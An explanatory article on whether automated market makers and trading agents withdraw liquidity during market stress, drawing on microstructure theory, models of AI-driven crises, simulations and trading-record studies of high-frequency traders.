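# Do automated agents stop working in a crisis, and who takes over when they do?

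## What it means for an automated agent to abandon its function

An automated agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that acts without a person approving each step. It abandons its function when it stops doing its assigned job, or does the opposite, while others still depend on it. This accusation is most familiar from financial markets, where critics say that the computers that quote prices withdraw together just when other traders need them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, raised the issue early, in its *Concept release on equity market structure* (2010), a paper inviting public comment. It asked whether the orders of fast computerised traders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed", or whether many such traders together kept quoted prices fairly stable.

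### What a market maker does

People who want to sell a share and people who want to buy it seldom arrive at the same moment. A market maker, or liquidity provider, trades with both by continuously offering to buy and to sell, and it earns the gap between its two prices. If someone sells it 100 shares at ten o'clock, it tries to resell them for slightly more to a buyer who arrives at five past. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) names two risks in this business. The market maker may get stuck with shares it does not want, and it may be trading with someone who knows more about what the shares are worth. Both risks grow in a sharp fall, because the shares it has just bought are already worth less and the seller may know why.

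The market maker supplies liquidity, the ease of buying or selling a given amount quickly without moving the price much. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes liquidity as the cost of quickly turning an asset into cash or cash into the asset. It measures liquidity by the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the number of orders waiting behind them, and how far the price moves when somebody trades.

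According to Gould and colleagues, more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, which is a list of every standing offer to buy or sell. If the highest offer to buy a share (the best bid) is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell it (the best ask) is $10.02, the spread between them is 2 cents. Further buy orders at lower prices make up the depth of the book on the buy side.

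| Price offered by buyers | Shares wanted, full depth | Shares wanted, half depth |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 150 |
| $9.99 | 400 | 200 |
| $9.98 | 500 | 250 |
| $9.97 | 600 | 300 |
| $9.96 | 700 | 350 |

An investor now sells 1,000 shares at once. With full depth, the sale uses up the 300 shares wanted at $10.00 and the 400 at $9.99, and takes 300 of the 500 at $9.98. The seller receives an average of $9.99 a share, and the best bid drops by 2 cents. With half the depth gone and nothing changed at the company, the same sale uses up every order down to $9.97 and takes 100 shares at $9.96. The seller receives an average of $9.98 a share, and the best bid drops by 4 cents.

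Real markets have lost far more than half their depth. In the first days of April 2025, as American tariff announcements unsettled investors, about 90% of the depth near the current price disappeared from the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, according to the trade publication Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. If the book in the table lost nine tenths of its orders, and each further cent down kept adding buyers at the same rate, selling 1,000 shares would push the best bid down 11 cents, to $9.89.

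This arithmetic assumes that the order book stays fixed, but in a real market, market makers would place new orders as soon as the large sale hit. The paper *Price fluctuations from the order book perspective* therefore calls a price move calculated this way a "virtual impact". Liquidity depends on both the orders already waiting and someone's readiness to replace them. A market maker can withdraw that readiness without changing any displayed orders, and nobody will notice until the next large sale.

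High-frequency traders now do most of the replacing of quotes. These are firms whose computers send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, usually trading the firm's own money. The SEC acknowledged in 2010 that the term had no clear definition and listed typical traits instead, such as very short holding periods and ending each day with almost no holdings. Estimates at the time typically attributed half or more of American share trading to such firms. A firm that makes markets this way may cancel 90% of its orders, many of them within a second. But a trader who moves a quote from $10.00 to $9.99 has to cancel the old one first, so a cancellation counts as leaving the market only if no new quote follows it.

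High-frequency traders generally have neither the formal duties nor the regular customers of the firms they displaced. Specialists on the old trading floors had privileges of time and place, and in return they had to quote prices and refrain from certain trades. Dealers off the exchange had few formal duties, but their regular customers could pressure them in bad times.

### Four kinds of abandonment

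The most common charge is that a market maker leaves by choice, because staying loses money. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model this decision in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. An investor who stays in the market pays a cost *c* and collects a larger sum *b* only if no crisis comes. One who leaves gets zero. Staying is therefore profitable, on average, as long as the chance of a crisis is below 1 − *c*/*b*. If staying costs 1 and a calm market returns 4, the investor should leave once that chance passes 75%. A machine that follows this rule is not malfunctioning, and better engineering would only make it follow the rule more exactly.

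The remedy has to change the trader's incentives or bind the trader in advance, and exchanges do some of both with designated market makers, who contract to keep quoting in return for lower fees or other benefits. According to an SEC notice, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) replaced its specialists with designated market makers, who had a duty to quote continuously. The exchange also required them to hold far more liquid assets than ordinary brokers so that, according to another SEC notice, they could still do the job under stress. How well such a duty works depends on its wording. Before the crash of 6 May 2010, some market makers had met their quoting obligations with "stub quotes", which were so far from the market price that nobody expected them to trade, and when all the nearer quotes had gone, shares changed hands at a penny or at $100,000, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day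 caused flash crash, say regulators* reported.

A safe stop looks like abandonment from outside, but the machine halts because its designers programmed it to do so when its confidence is low or it reaches a limit. A trading program should stop quoting prices when its price feed becomes inconsistent, and a regulator who fined a firm for that would encourage firms to trade on bad data. A safe stop requires another provider to do the work in the meantime and a rule for when and how the machine restarts.

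Technical failure is different again, because the owner wants to keep the system running but cannot. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) gives the example of the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted firms in 2024. No fee would have kept those computers running. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or be able to rebuild a core system quickly from "bare metal", or empty hardware.

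The last kind is reversal, in which a market maker that has been buying begins to sell into the fall. In the earlier example of the half-empty book, just after the sale of 1,000 shares, buyers still want 250 shares at $9.96 and 400 at $9.95. If one market maker bought 500 of the shares sold, now holds more than its limit allows, and sells them all at once, the best bid falls another cent to $9.95. The book has then absorbed 1,500 shares of selling, although investors wanted to sell only 1,000. The firm would still pass a check on whether it was active in the market. A duty to be present therefore does little against reversal, and the remedy has to govern what the firm does after it trades. Designated market makers in New York must put new quotes back into the book after they trade aggressively against other people's orders. In a letter defending its rules, the NYSE pointed out that market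 makers on other exchanges may trade this way almost without restriction and with no such duty to return.

In real cases, an exit can be both a safe stop and a choice. A firm that programs its computers to quit after losing a million dollars has built a safe stop, but it chose the limit and might have set it at five million if staying had paid better. A useful test is whether money or a contract would have kept the agent working. If so, the exit was a choice, regardless of how the software logged it.

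### Why leaving together is worse than leaving

When one market maker withdraws, the effect on others is usually small because the remaining market makers take up its share. Correlated withdrawal, in which many agents stop at about the same time in response to the same trigger, is more dangerous. Suppose ten market makers each supply a tenth of the depth, and each is absent 5% of the time. If their absences are independent, at least half of them will be absent at once about 0.006% of the time. If they all withdraw in response to the same trigger, the order book will be empty 5% of the time. Each firm is absent equally often in both cases, so examining firms individually would not reveal the difference.

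In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a crisis occurs once the share of investors who leave reaches the system's resilience. If resilience is 0.3, a crisis begins when 30% of investors leave, while the loss of 29% does no lasting harm. Each exit also makes a crisis more likely, which brings the remaining investors closer to the point where leaving is the better choice. The model covers investors in general, but a market maker holding falling shares faces much the same choice.

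They expect AI systems to be especially prone to this because the systems learn from overlapping data, often share a design, and act faster than people. Breeden has the same worry about trading agents that respond alike to the same prompts, but adds in the speech that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

An engineer who designs a safe stop for one machine can normally assume that other machines will carry on. That assumption fails when all the machines run the same rule and meet the same conditions. A whole fleet of robotaxis stopping at dead traffic lights can block a city's streets, whereas one would be only a nuisance. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI is least reliable when people need it most, because each financial crisis differs in its details from those in the historical data. If they are right, machines built to halt when uncertainty is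 high will tend to halt together in a crisis.

Stopping everything is not always wrong. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading for everyone when prices move beyond a limit. Unlike separate decisions by many firms to stop, it prevents anyone from selling into an empty order book during the pause. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange operator CME, credited a five-second pause of this kind with letting liquidity return on 6 May 2010. The pause also had a fixed end, which gave traders a common time to come back. Firms that stop on their own have no agreed time to return, and each has reason to let another go first.

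### Three questions, and what could answer them

The charge that automated agents abandon their function in a crisis raises three questions. Do they stop working at the same time? Do they stop more than people would in their place? Who can take over when they stop?

A theoretical model can show the conditions under which automated traders leave the market together because leaving is each one's best response to the others, but it can't show how often those conditions arise. Trading records can show this if they identify which orders came from fast traders. The results depend heavily on how a study defines an extreme price movement, which is an unusually large, fast price change, because studies use different statistical thresholds. A reconstruction of a single breakdown gives the order of events, sometimes second by second, and can show whether a trader chose to leave or had a technical fault.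 But investigators reconstruct only the days that went wrong, so there are no official reports on days when automated traders stayed and nothing happened.

Comparing automated traders with human ones is hard because their obligations may differ too. A floor specialist of the 1980s had a duty to quote and a high-frequency trader of 2010 did not, so if the specialist stayed longer, the duty may be the reason. Comparing traders under contract with traders who are free to leave helps separate the effect of the duty from that of automation. Simulations can also help, because a researcher can run the same shock again with a different agent. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained by simple trial and error coordinated well but slid into something like bank runs, while agents built on large language models ran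 less often and behaved less predictably. The answer may therefore depend on the type of machine, and a simulated market doesn't show how either type would behave with real money at stake.

Who can take over depends on fallback capacity, which is the people, skills, equipment and authority needed to do the job when the automated system does not. All four must be present at once. A retired trader may have the skill but no permission to trade, and a bank may have the money but no one available who can price the shares. One form of fallback capacity is a backstop, an institution such as a central bank that steps in when the usual providers have left. Another is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, which Breeden describes as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions during disruption. A fallback that has never been needed has no record showing whether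 it would work. Evidence on who can take over has to come largely from outside trading, from fleets and power equipment that stopped all at once and from studies of deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work.

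## Models of why market makers leave together

Market makers can stop quoting in the same minute without any agreement or software fault. Economists have described several reasons a market maker may stop: too many of its customers know more than it does, it runs out of money to hold the shares it buys, or it puts its survival ahead of its profit. Much of this theory predates automated trading and applies just as well to human specialists.

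### Customers who know more

A market maker loses money to people who know something about a share and has to earn that money back from everyone else. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of this principle. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) turned the principle into a way of calculating the spread.

Suppose a share is worth either 100 + *J* or 100 − *J* dollars, with equal odds, and a fraction *m* of traders know which. The others buy or sell at random, whatever the price. The market maker offers to sell at 100 + *s*. When someone buys, there is a chance *m* that the buyer knows the share is worth 100 + *J*, and then the market maker loses *J* − *s*. Otherwise the buyer knows nothing, the share is worth 100 on average, and the market maker gains *s*. It breaks even when

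(1 − *m*)*s* = *m*(*J* − *s*), which simplifies to *s* = *mJ*.

By the same reasoning, its buying price is 100 − *mJ*, so *mJ* is half the spread. In a calm market, where 5% of traders know the true value and *J* is 20 cents, the half-spread is one cent and the quotes are $99.99 and $100.01. In a stressed market, where half of traders know it and *J* is $2, the half-spread is $1 and the quotes are $99 and $101. A market maker that kept its calm-market quotes in the stressed market would lose an average of 99 cents per share traded.

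No market maker has left this market, but an investor who needs to sell near $100 finds no buyer within a dollar of that price, which may be as bad as finding no buyer at all. All market makers in the share widen their quotes at the same time because *m* and *J* describe the share and its traders, and so are the same for every firm.

The market can also close completely if uninformed traders are sensitive to price, unlike in the calculation above, where they accept any price. A wide spread then drives them away and leaves the market maker with mostly informed customers, so it has to widen the spread again. Glosten and Milgrom give an example in which a share is worth either $1 or $11 and the market maker cannot break even at any selling price once 30% of traders are informed.

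A closed market then tends to stay closed, because trades carry information. In the stressed market above, one purchase at $101 raises the market maker's estimate of the share's value from $100 to $101. Its next quotes are $100 and $101.60, so the spread narrows from $2.00 to $1.60. If nobody trades, this narrowing never starts. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that the market will reopen only when the informed traders leave or their news becomes public some other way. They suggest that everyone could be better off if the market maker had to accept losses on some trades and could recover them on others. Exchanges now have roughly this arrangement with designated market makers.

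### Money that runs out

Glosten and Milgrom assumed a market maker with unlimited cash and shares. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, instead limited how much it could borrow. A trader who buys a share can borrow only part of the price against it. The trader has to put up the rest, called the margin, and the total margin on all its positions cannot exceed its capital.

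For example, a firm with $1 million of capital and a 10% margin can hold $10 million of shares. If prices fall by 5%, it loses $500,000, and its remaining $500,000 supports only $5 million of shares. It still holds $9.5 million, so it must sell $4.5 million into a falling market. If its lender also raises the margin to 15%, it must sell about $6.2 million instead. These sales push the price down further, which causes more losses (the "loss spiral") and leads lenders to raise margins again (the "margin spiral").

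The two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each $1 fall in price leads to a further fall of 25 cents through losses and another 25 cents through margins. After all the rounds of selling, either spiral alone would add 33 cents to an initial fall of $1, while both together would add $1.

Lenders raise margins in a falling market because they set them to cover all but the most extreme price moves, and they estimate the likely size of price moves from recent prices. They often cannot tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because buyers were scarce. A lender who knew that buyers were only temporarily scarce would lower the margin, because the expected rebound would protect the loan. The spiral therefore depends on lenders not knowing why prices fell. In the crash of October 1987, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York urged lenders to relax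 their terms.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show why liquidity can vanish suddenly. In their numerical example, a share is worth 120 and the traders who supply liquidity have capital of 900. The price can settle either at 120, with low margins and plenty of liquidity, or at about 94, with high margins and little liquidity. If the traders lose 150 of that capital, only the lower price is possible. Because the same traders supply liquidity in many securities from one pool of capital, liquidity drops in all of them at once.

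The 1987 crash fits this account well. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that thirteen specialist firms on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left by the end of trading on 19 October. One bank had raised its margin for all specialists from 25% to 30%, and the margin on a stock index futures contract tripled that month, from $5,000 to $15,000. Being human and having a duty to quote did not give these specialists the money to do so. The account fits a high-frequency trader less well, because a firm that ends each day with almost no holdings has little to lose on them and little to borrow against. Its own limits on how much it may hold can still stop it from buying.

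### From profit to survival

Danielsson and Uthemann base their account of AI and crises on a rule from the 1950s, that a financial firm maximises its profit subject to not going bankrupt. On an ordinary day, this condition hardly affects what the firm does. When bankruptcy becomes a real possibility, avoiding it overrides everything else, and a firm that was buying for profit an hour earlier sells what it can and hoards cash. Firms also hurry, because the first to sell gets the best price.

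Their formula shows how speed makes this worse. In the example from the previous section, staying in the market costs 1 and returns 4 if no crisis comes. If all investors can leave whenever they try, a crisis occurs whenever the system's resilience is below 1/4, or 0.25. If all investors are human and slow, and only 60% of their attempts to leave succeed, the critical level drops to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, because failed attempts keep money in the market and a rush to leave does less damage. If AI systems that always succeed replace half of the humans, the average success rate rises to 80% and the critical level to 0.20. A market with a resilience of 0.18 would therefore survive with only human investors but fail with the mixed group, although nobody's preferences or information have changed.

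In this model, more accurate information makes investors behave more alike without changing the critical level. When information is poor, some investors stay in a failing market and others leave a sound one. When it is nearly perfect, everyone stays when conditions are above the critical level and leaves when they are below it. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to absorb small shocks and make ordinary days calmer, but to make severe crises faster and worse.

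The 60% in this example is an illustration, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate the real figure. The formula would apply equally to a simple program that sells quickly when a price crosses a set threshold, so their claim that AI systems in particular will act alike needs evidence from outside the model.

### What a shared trigger does to the odds

A falling price, a lender's margin requirements and news about a share all affect competing market makers at about the same time. Even if such shared triggers are rare, they account for most of the probability that all the firms leave together.

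The previous section considered ten market makers, each absent 5% of the time, whose absences were either independent or all due to a single cause. The two cases can also mix. Suppose that one trigger, active 1% of the time, removes all ten, and that each firm's remaining absences have separate causes. All ten are then absent together 1% of the time, an average of nearly four minutes per American trading day. If all absences were independent, this would happen for about one second in 1.7 million years of trading.

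Someone comparing the firms in pairs could easily miss this, because the correlation between any two firms' absences in the mixed case is only about 0.19. It is that low because four fifths of each firm's absences are still unrelated to the other firms' absences. The pattern may be even harder to see in calm periods. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, hypothesise that trading systems which encode market data in similar ways can make varied forecasts on normal days and then err together under stress.

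### Leaving at one level and returning at another

Market makers may not return as soon as the trigger that drove them out eases. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, gives a reason, using a model of a type of market common in cryptocurrency trading, where traders deal with a pool of assets and a formula sets the price. Herd-followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Trend-chasers, whom Aldridge calls riders, join each new trend for profit and get out one period later. Market makers take the other side of the herd's trades in return for a spread, and they lose money when the trend continues.

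In Aldridge's worked case, the herd size is 0.3 and the market makers earn 0.2 on each unit they trade. Their expected loss per unit is 0.3 times the chance that the next price move goes the same way as the last, so they break even when that chance is two thirds.

Trend-chasers raise this chance and market makers lower it, and one unit of either cancels one unit of the other. While the market makers are offsetting 0.3 of the trend-chasing capital, they can withstand a total of up to 0.51. Above that they lose money, and each one that leaves increases the losses of the rest, so they all leave. Nothing then offsets the trend-chasers, so returning is profitable only once trend-chasing capital falls below 0.21, which is the exit point minus the 0.3 that the market makers used to offset. Between 0.21 and 0.51, whether the market has market makers depends on its history, an effect economists call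 hysteresis.

A regulator who restored the conditions from just before the market makers left would therefore not bring them back. In Aldridge's simulations, in which traders adjust gradually, the gap between the exit and return thresholds was even wider, with market makers leaving at about 0.6 and returning at about 0.1. Paying them a larger spread raises both thresholds, so they stay longer and come back sooner.

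All the market makers in the worked case leave, but the effect on prices is moderate, with the average run of falling prices lengthening from 3.00 periods to 3.37. However, Aldridge measures how long these runs last, not how far an investor's own sale would move the price.

Volatility, the usual measure of how much prices vary, would give no warning of the herding that drives market makers out. A market that falls four times and then rises four times has the same volatility as one that alternates between four falls and four rises of the same size, but in the first market the losses come in a row.

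Aldridge proves a general version of this for a simpler market without market makers. Each period's return is a push of fixed size plus random news. The push goes the same way as the last price move in a market of herd-followers, and the opposite way in a market of traders who bet against that move. Over time, both markets get as many pushes up as down, so their single-period returns have exactly the same distribution, with the same volatility and frequency of large losses. Trading volume is also the same. But if the push is as large as a typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

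A regulator can tell the two apart by counting how often a price move repeats the direction of the one before. By Aldridge's formula, 27 observations are enough to get the answer right 95% of the time when the push is as large as typical news. When the push is a tenth as large, the formula requires about 2,700 observations, or some 112 days of hourly prices in a market that never closes. The test is then too slow to warn of an exit in the next few minutes, though it can still describe how a market usually behaves.

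Real price data do not yet support the theory. Hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026 showed no net tendency for price moves to continue or reverse. Bad hours clustered, but Aldridge attributes this to turbulent periods in general, which the model leaves out. Aldridge proposes to test the prediction that market makers exit suddenly and return late, which nobody has yet observed in these data.

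### When market makers leave and the market holds

In a simulation in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (Novotny, 2026), a mass exit of market makers did not harm the market they left, contrary to what the work above suggests. Ten market makers quote in two markets, one in turmoil and the other calm. Turmoil in the first raises the margins they must pay, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account, and those that run short of money withdraw from both. In the calm market, the number of active market makers fell from ten to about 6.5 on average, and in some runs to nearly one.

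Novotny measured stress as the share of time when the order book had no buyers or no sellers. In the calm market, this share was 0.00016 higher than in runs where both markets were calm, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding forced sales by the market makers, and then a group of heavily indebted investors who had to sell when prices fell, made no detectable difference either.

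The market held because other traders kept posting offers to buy and sell around the share's underlying value, however far the price had strayed from it. Novotny calls this the anchor. When a burst of selling hit an anchored market directly, one side of the order book was empty for 70% to 88% of the burst. Afterwards the price returned to exactly its earlier level and the book refilled. Novotny then weakened the anchor step by step, so that these traders posted their offers around the latest price instead. With no anchor at all, one side of the book was empty about 30% of the time, whether or not the neighbouring market was in turmoil. Novotny concludes that a liquidity crisis in this model is a failure of anchoring, not of market making.

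This result is a real objection to the idea that withdrawal alone causes a crisis, but it depends on two design choices. First, Novotny's anchoring traders know what the share is worth and never leave, so the simulated market has fallback capacity built in. In Glosten and Milgrom's stressed market, by contrast, the only people who know the share's value are those trading against the market maker. Second, the simulation registers stress only when one side of the order book is completely empty. In a version with a single market maker, the depth it offered in the calm market fell by 64% and its spread more than doubled. The measure of stress barely moved, although an investor with a large order to sell would have noticed the difference.

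A related simulation shows that an order book can also empty when nobody withdraws. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. I* (2026), Novotny filled a market with trend-followers while the traders who supply liquidity kept posting orders. At the highest level of herding, one side of the book was empty about 34% of the time, because the trend-followers used up orders faster than the other traders could replace them. Investigators who find an empty book therefore have to check whether market makers cancelled their orders or had them all filled.

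The models also differ in how suddenly trouble arrives. Aldridge's market makers all leave at a single point, while stress in Novotny's first simulation builds smoothly as herding increases. The onset is also smooth in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), where a weaker anchor empties the book only if some traders have borrowed heavily. Part of the difference may come from Aldridge's assumption that all market makers earn the same spread and face the same losses, so they reach their break-even point together. Firms with different costs would reach it at different times, though each exit would still make staying more expensive for the rest. Neither Aldridge nor Novotny measured how much break-even points differ among real firms, or how much of a real order book comes from traders who would stay through a crisis.

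## Trading records: what fast traders do when prices move sharply

Public price data don't identify who traded, so they cannot show how many traders would stay through a crisis. But a few exchanges and regulators have given researchers records that label each trader by type. These records show which types of trader pushed the price during a sharp movement and which traded against it.

### One stock or several at once

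*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) uses records from the Nasdaq exchange for 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 firms as high-frequency traders because they traded often, held small positions during the day and ended it with almost none. For each trade, the records show which type of trader supplied liquidity by posting an offer and which type used it up by accepting that offer. Sokolov, a co-author, describes the study in full in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

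The researchers divided trading in the 40 largest stocks into 45.2 million ten-second intervals. They subtracted from each price change the part they could attribute to the whole market's movement, and called the largest 0.1% of what remained extreme price movements. These 45,200 movements had an average price change of 0.48%, about 17 times the usual change in ten seconds. Each stock had slightly more than two of them per trading day on average, so "extreme" is a relative term. But two thirds of them fell in September, October and November 2008, so the sample comes largely from the financial crisis.

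In the average extreme price movement, traders who accepted standing offers traded a net 7,665 shares in the direction of the movement. By Sokolov's figures, high-frequency traders accounted for 30% of this net trading, and their own standing offers absorbed 33% of it. In a fall, this means they bought 243 more shares than they sold, out of about 15,400 traded.

That small average combines two opposite patterns. High-frequency traders traded 1,296 shares against the price movement when one stock moved alone, but when two or more moved in the same ten seconds, they traded 549 shares per stock in the direction of the movement, which made the movement worse.

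| Stocks moving at once | Extreme movements | Net trading by high-frequency traders, in shares per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,296 against the movement |
| 2 | 7,326 | 55 against (too few to distinguish from zero) |
| 3 | 4,353 | 389 with the movement |
| 5 | 2,210 | 288 with the movement |
| 10 | 690 | 796 with the movement |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 with the movement |

Trading in the direction of the price movement is what the opening section called reversal. High-frequency traders also withdrew to some extent. As more stocks moved together, they supplied and used less liquidity in each one, but the amount they supplied fell faster than the amount they used.

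The researchers found the same contrast between one stock and several when they chose the movements without removing the market's own movement from the data, and when they adjusted for how volatile prices were at the time. However, high-frequency traders usually trade in the direction of price changes, and they did so less than usual, given the size of the changes, even when several stocks moved at once.

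Simultaneous movements made up 57% of the sample. If the 40 stocks had moved independently, the figure would have been about 4%. Part of the gap arises because the movements clustered in the crisis months and in the first hour of trading, but shared triggers like those described in the previous section would also produce it.

Brogaard and colleagues think the firms' risk limits explain the switch. They estimated how much high-frequency traders could lose in the next ten seconds on positions they had just acquired if prices turned sharply against them. The figure was $287 in an ordinary interval, $936 when one stock moved sharply and over $5,000 when more than ten did. This fits Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account of traders who use one pool of capital to trade many securities. The evidence is indirect because the records don't include the firms' capital or risk limits. Even $5,000 is a trivial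 sum for 26 trading firms. The estimate also combines positions gained by selling during a fall with those gained by buying.

Repeated movements had a similar effect. High-frequency traders traded against the first four movements in the same direction on a given day, were roughly neutral from the fifth to the tenth, and traded with the movement after that. Contracts that require market makers to quote prices may not remove the problem. *Do Designated Market Makers Provide Liquidity During Downward Extreme Price Movements?* (2025) found the same difference between movements in one stock and movements in several among contracted market makers in France.

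### Volatility alone does not drive market makers out

The Nasdaq records pool all 26 firms, so they cannot show whether the firms acted together. Toronto Stock Exchange records from 2006 track individual traders, so they can provide direct evidence. Anand and Venkataraman (2016) used these records in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making* and found that market makers scaled back in unison when conditions were unfavourable, even in large stocks and among the most active market makers. Liquidity therefore fell simultaneously across market makers in the same stock and across different stocks.

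Anand and Venkataraman found that market makers participated more in trading, and earned more, when a stock was more volatile, even after allowing for its trading volume. They left when their profits fell or their risks rose. These findings fit Aldridge's argument that market makers leave because of long runs of price moves in one direction, which volatility does not measure.

Indian records support the same conclusion. The National Stock Exchange of India marks every order to show whether an algorithm sent it and whether it was for the firm's own account or a client's. Nawn and Banerjee (2019), in *Do Proprietary Algorithmic Traders Withdraw Liquidity during Market Stress?*, used these marks to rebuild the order books of the 50 largest stocks for every minute of 2013 and measure each group's share of the depth near the best prices.

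Algorithms trading for their own firms posted more depth after a stock had become volatile and after an extreme price move. In the minutes when a stock fell most sharply, they placed a larger share of the buy orders near the top of the book. After the whole market had been volatile, they posted more depth by one measure of volatility and about the same by another. Nawn and Banerjee used orders revised within three milliseconds to identify high-frequency traders, and these orders followed the same pattern. By contrast, algorithms handling clients' orders and traders who used no algorithm reduced their supply.

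The firms' algorithms added less depth when the volatility came from new information than when prices soon bounced back, as Glosten and Milgrom's theory predicts.

### Posted orders and completed trades

The Indian result seems to conflict with the Nasdaq one, in which high-frequency traders made things worse when several stocks moved. Part of the conflict arises because Nawn and Banerjee counted orders waiting in the book, while Brogaard and colleagues counted completed trades. If a firm posts orders to buy 500 shares in a falling market and also sells 800 shares to other people's standing buy orders, counting waiting orders gives 500 shares of support, while counting trades gives 300 shares of net selling if all the firm's buy orders are filled. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nawn and Banerjee found that their results held after they allowed for the firms' own aggressive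 orders. The two markets also had different rules, traders and circumstances, and 2013 had no crisis comparable to that of autumn 2008.

The spread is an even weaker guide than depth. Xu (2023), in *High Frequency Market Making During Stressed Periods*, argues that high-frequency market makers keep quoting narrow spreads in volatile periods but are not always available at those prices and trade less volume at them. This limits their losses to informed customers without charging everybody more. Uninformed investors pay a smaller spread than informed ones, and Xu concludes that the market is more liquid with these firms than without them.

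Someone who wants to sell 50 shares may therefore not notice a crisis. In the order book from the opening section, buyers wanted 300 shares at $10.00. If they wanted only 50, the quoted spread would still be 2 cents, and a person selling 50 shares would still get $10.00 for each. But a fund selling 1,000 would get a worse price.

### Early and late in the same movement

Market makers can also withdraw and return within a single price movement. *Strategic Liquidity Provision and Extreme Volatility Spikes*, a paper in *Management Science*, found that market makers supply more liquidity towards the end of a typical spike. They let the price move away from what the stock is worth, then profit by correcting it.

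The abstract closely follows that of an earlier working paper, *How do Extreme Price Movements End?* (Zhang, Brogaard and Sokolov, 2020). That paper used every order that traders placed, changed or cancelled on Nasdaq. It also set a stricter threshold, counting only the largest 0.01% of ten-second price changes. A stock has a change that large about once every four or five trading days.

The paper compared two theories of how market makers respond to a sharp fall in prices. In the first, they reach the limit of what they can hold and cancel their orders, and the fall ends only when the sellers have finished. In the second, they wait until the price is low enough to make buying worthwhile, and their buying ends the fall. Under the first theory, market makers should cancel more orders in the price's path than they add, and under the second, the reverse. According to passages from the paper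 quoted in Quantpedia's *Market Makers and Extreme Price Movements* (2020), market makers scaled back at first but stepped in later, which supports the second theory.

The paper also cites a theoretical argument that this delay helps the market, because firms that wait are more likely to have money left when the selling is heaviest. But an investor who has to sell in the first few seconds still gets a bad price. On this evidence, market makers may disappear and then stop the fall within the same ten seconds, so their critics and defenders may both be describing what happens.

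Sokolov's thesis includes another test of whether liquidity vanishes, this time during the largest 10% of price movements, a much looser threshold. In 60 large Canadian stocks, moving the price by a hundredth of a percent took net buying or selling of 913 shares during these movements, compared with 450 during smaller ones. Sokolov concludes that the chance to profit from a rebound usually outweighs the fear of holding a falling stock. But with a threshold this loose, the test covers behaviour in busy markets more than in crises.

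*High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) used the same Nasdaq database but reached a very different result. It studied extreme price movements lasting about a second and a half in 74 large, medium and small stocks. High-frequency traders made these movements worse, and the other traders helped prices recover.

They object that a fixed ten-second interval can hide a crash. On 22 January 2008, for example, Apple's share price fell by 5.06% in 1.18 seconds and then returned to its earlier level. Comparing prices at the start and end of a ten-second interval could miss most of such a fall, and would count trades from the recovery as part of the crash.

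The length of the interval cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Brogaard and colleagues repeated their main tests with one-second intervals and got similar results. The choice of stocks probably matters too. In a regression that allowed for other influences, Desagre and colleagues found that high-frequency traders used up less liquidity than usual during extreme movements in large stocks, but more in small ones. Brogaard and colleagues left out small stocks because they traded too rarely for reliable statistics. Desagre and colleagues call the behaviour they found ambiguous.

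### Turning with a large order

A crisis often begins when somebody has to sell a great deal. Large orders on ordinary days show, on a smaller scale, how high-frequency traders respond to this kind of pressure. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied almost 1.2 million purchases and sales of at least $100,000 in Canada between January 2012 and June 2013. These trades took three hours on average. The Canadian regulator's records gave each trader a code, so the researchers could follow the same high-frequency market maker from one trade to the next.

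When no large order was under way, the leading market maker in a stock shed 21.6% of a moderate position every 15 minutes. During a large order it shed 32.4%, which cut the time needed to shed half the position from about 43 minutes to 27. If a pension fund is selling, the market maker has probably bought some of the fund's shares, and it now competes with the fund by selling them while the fund is still trying to sell the rest.

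Korajczyk and Murphy also asked whether market makers mainly stopped buying from such a seller or began selling alongside it. They found that market makers mainly began selling alongside it. Market makers' trades in the same direction as the large order rose significantly, while their trades in the opposite direction rose slightly. They also cancelled more of the orders that would have met the large one, which removed some liquidity, but this mattered less than their switch to trading in the same direction. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019) found in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* that high-frequency traders in Sweden first traded against large orders and later joined them.

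A change in Canadian fees came close to an experiment. From 1 April 2012, the regulator charged traders for every message they sent, and high-frequency traders then sent 21% fewer orders. The cost of a large trade has a fixed part, which reflects the spread, and a part that grows with the size of the trade. After the change, the fixed part rose by 3.0 hundredths of a percent and the growing part fell by about 15%. For a trade of *V* dollars, the total change, in hundredths of a percent, was

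3.0 − 0.98 × ln(*V*/100,000).

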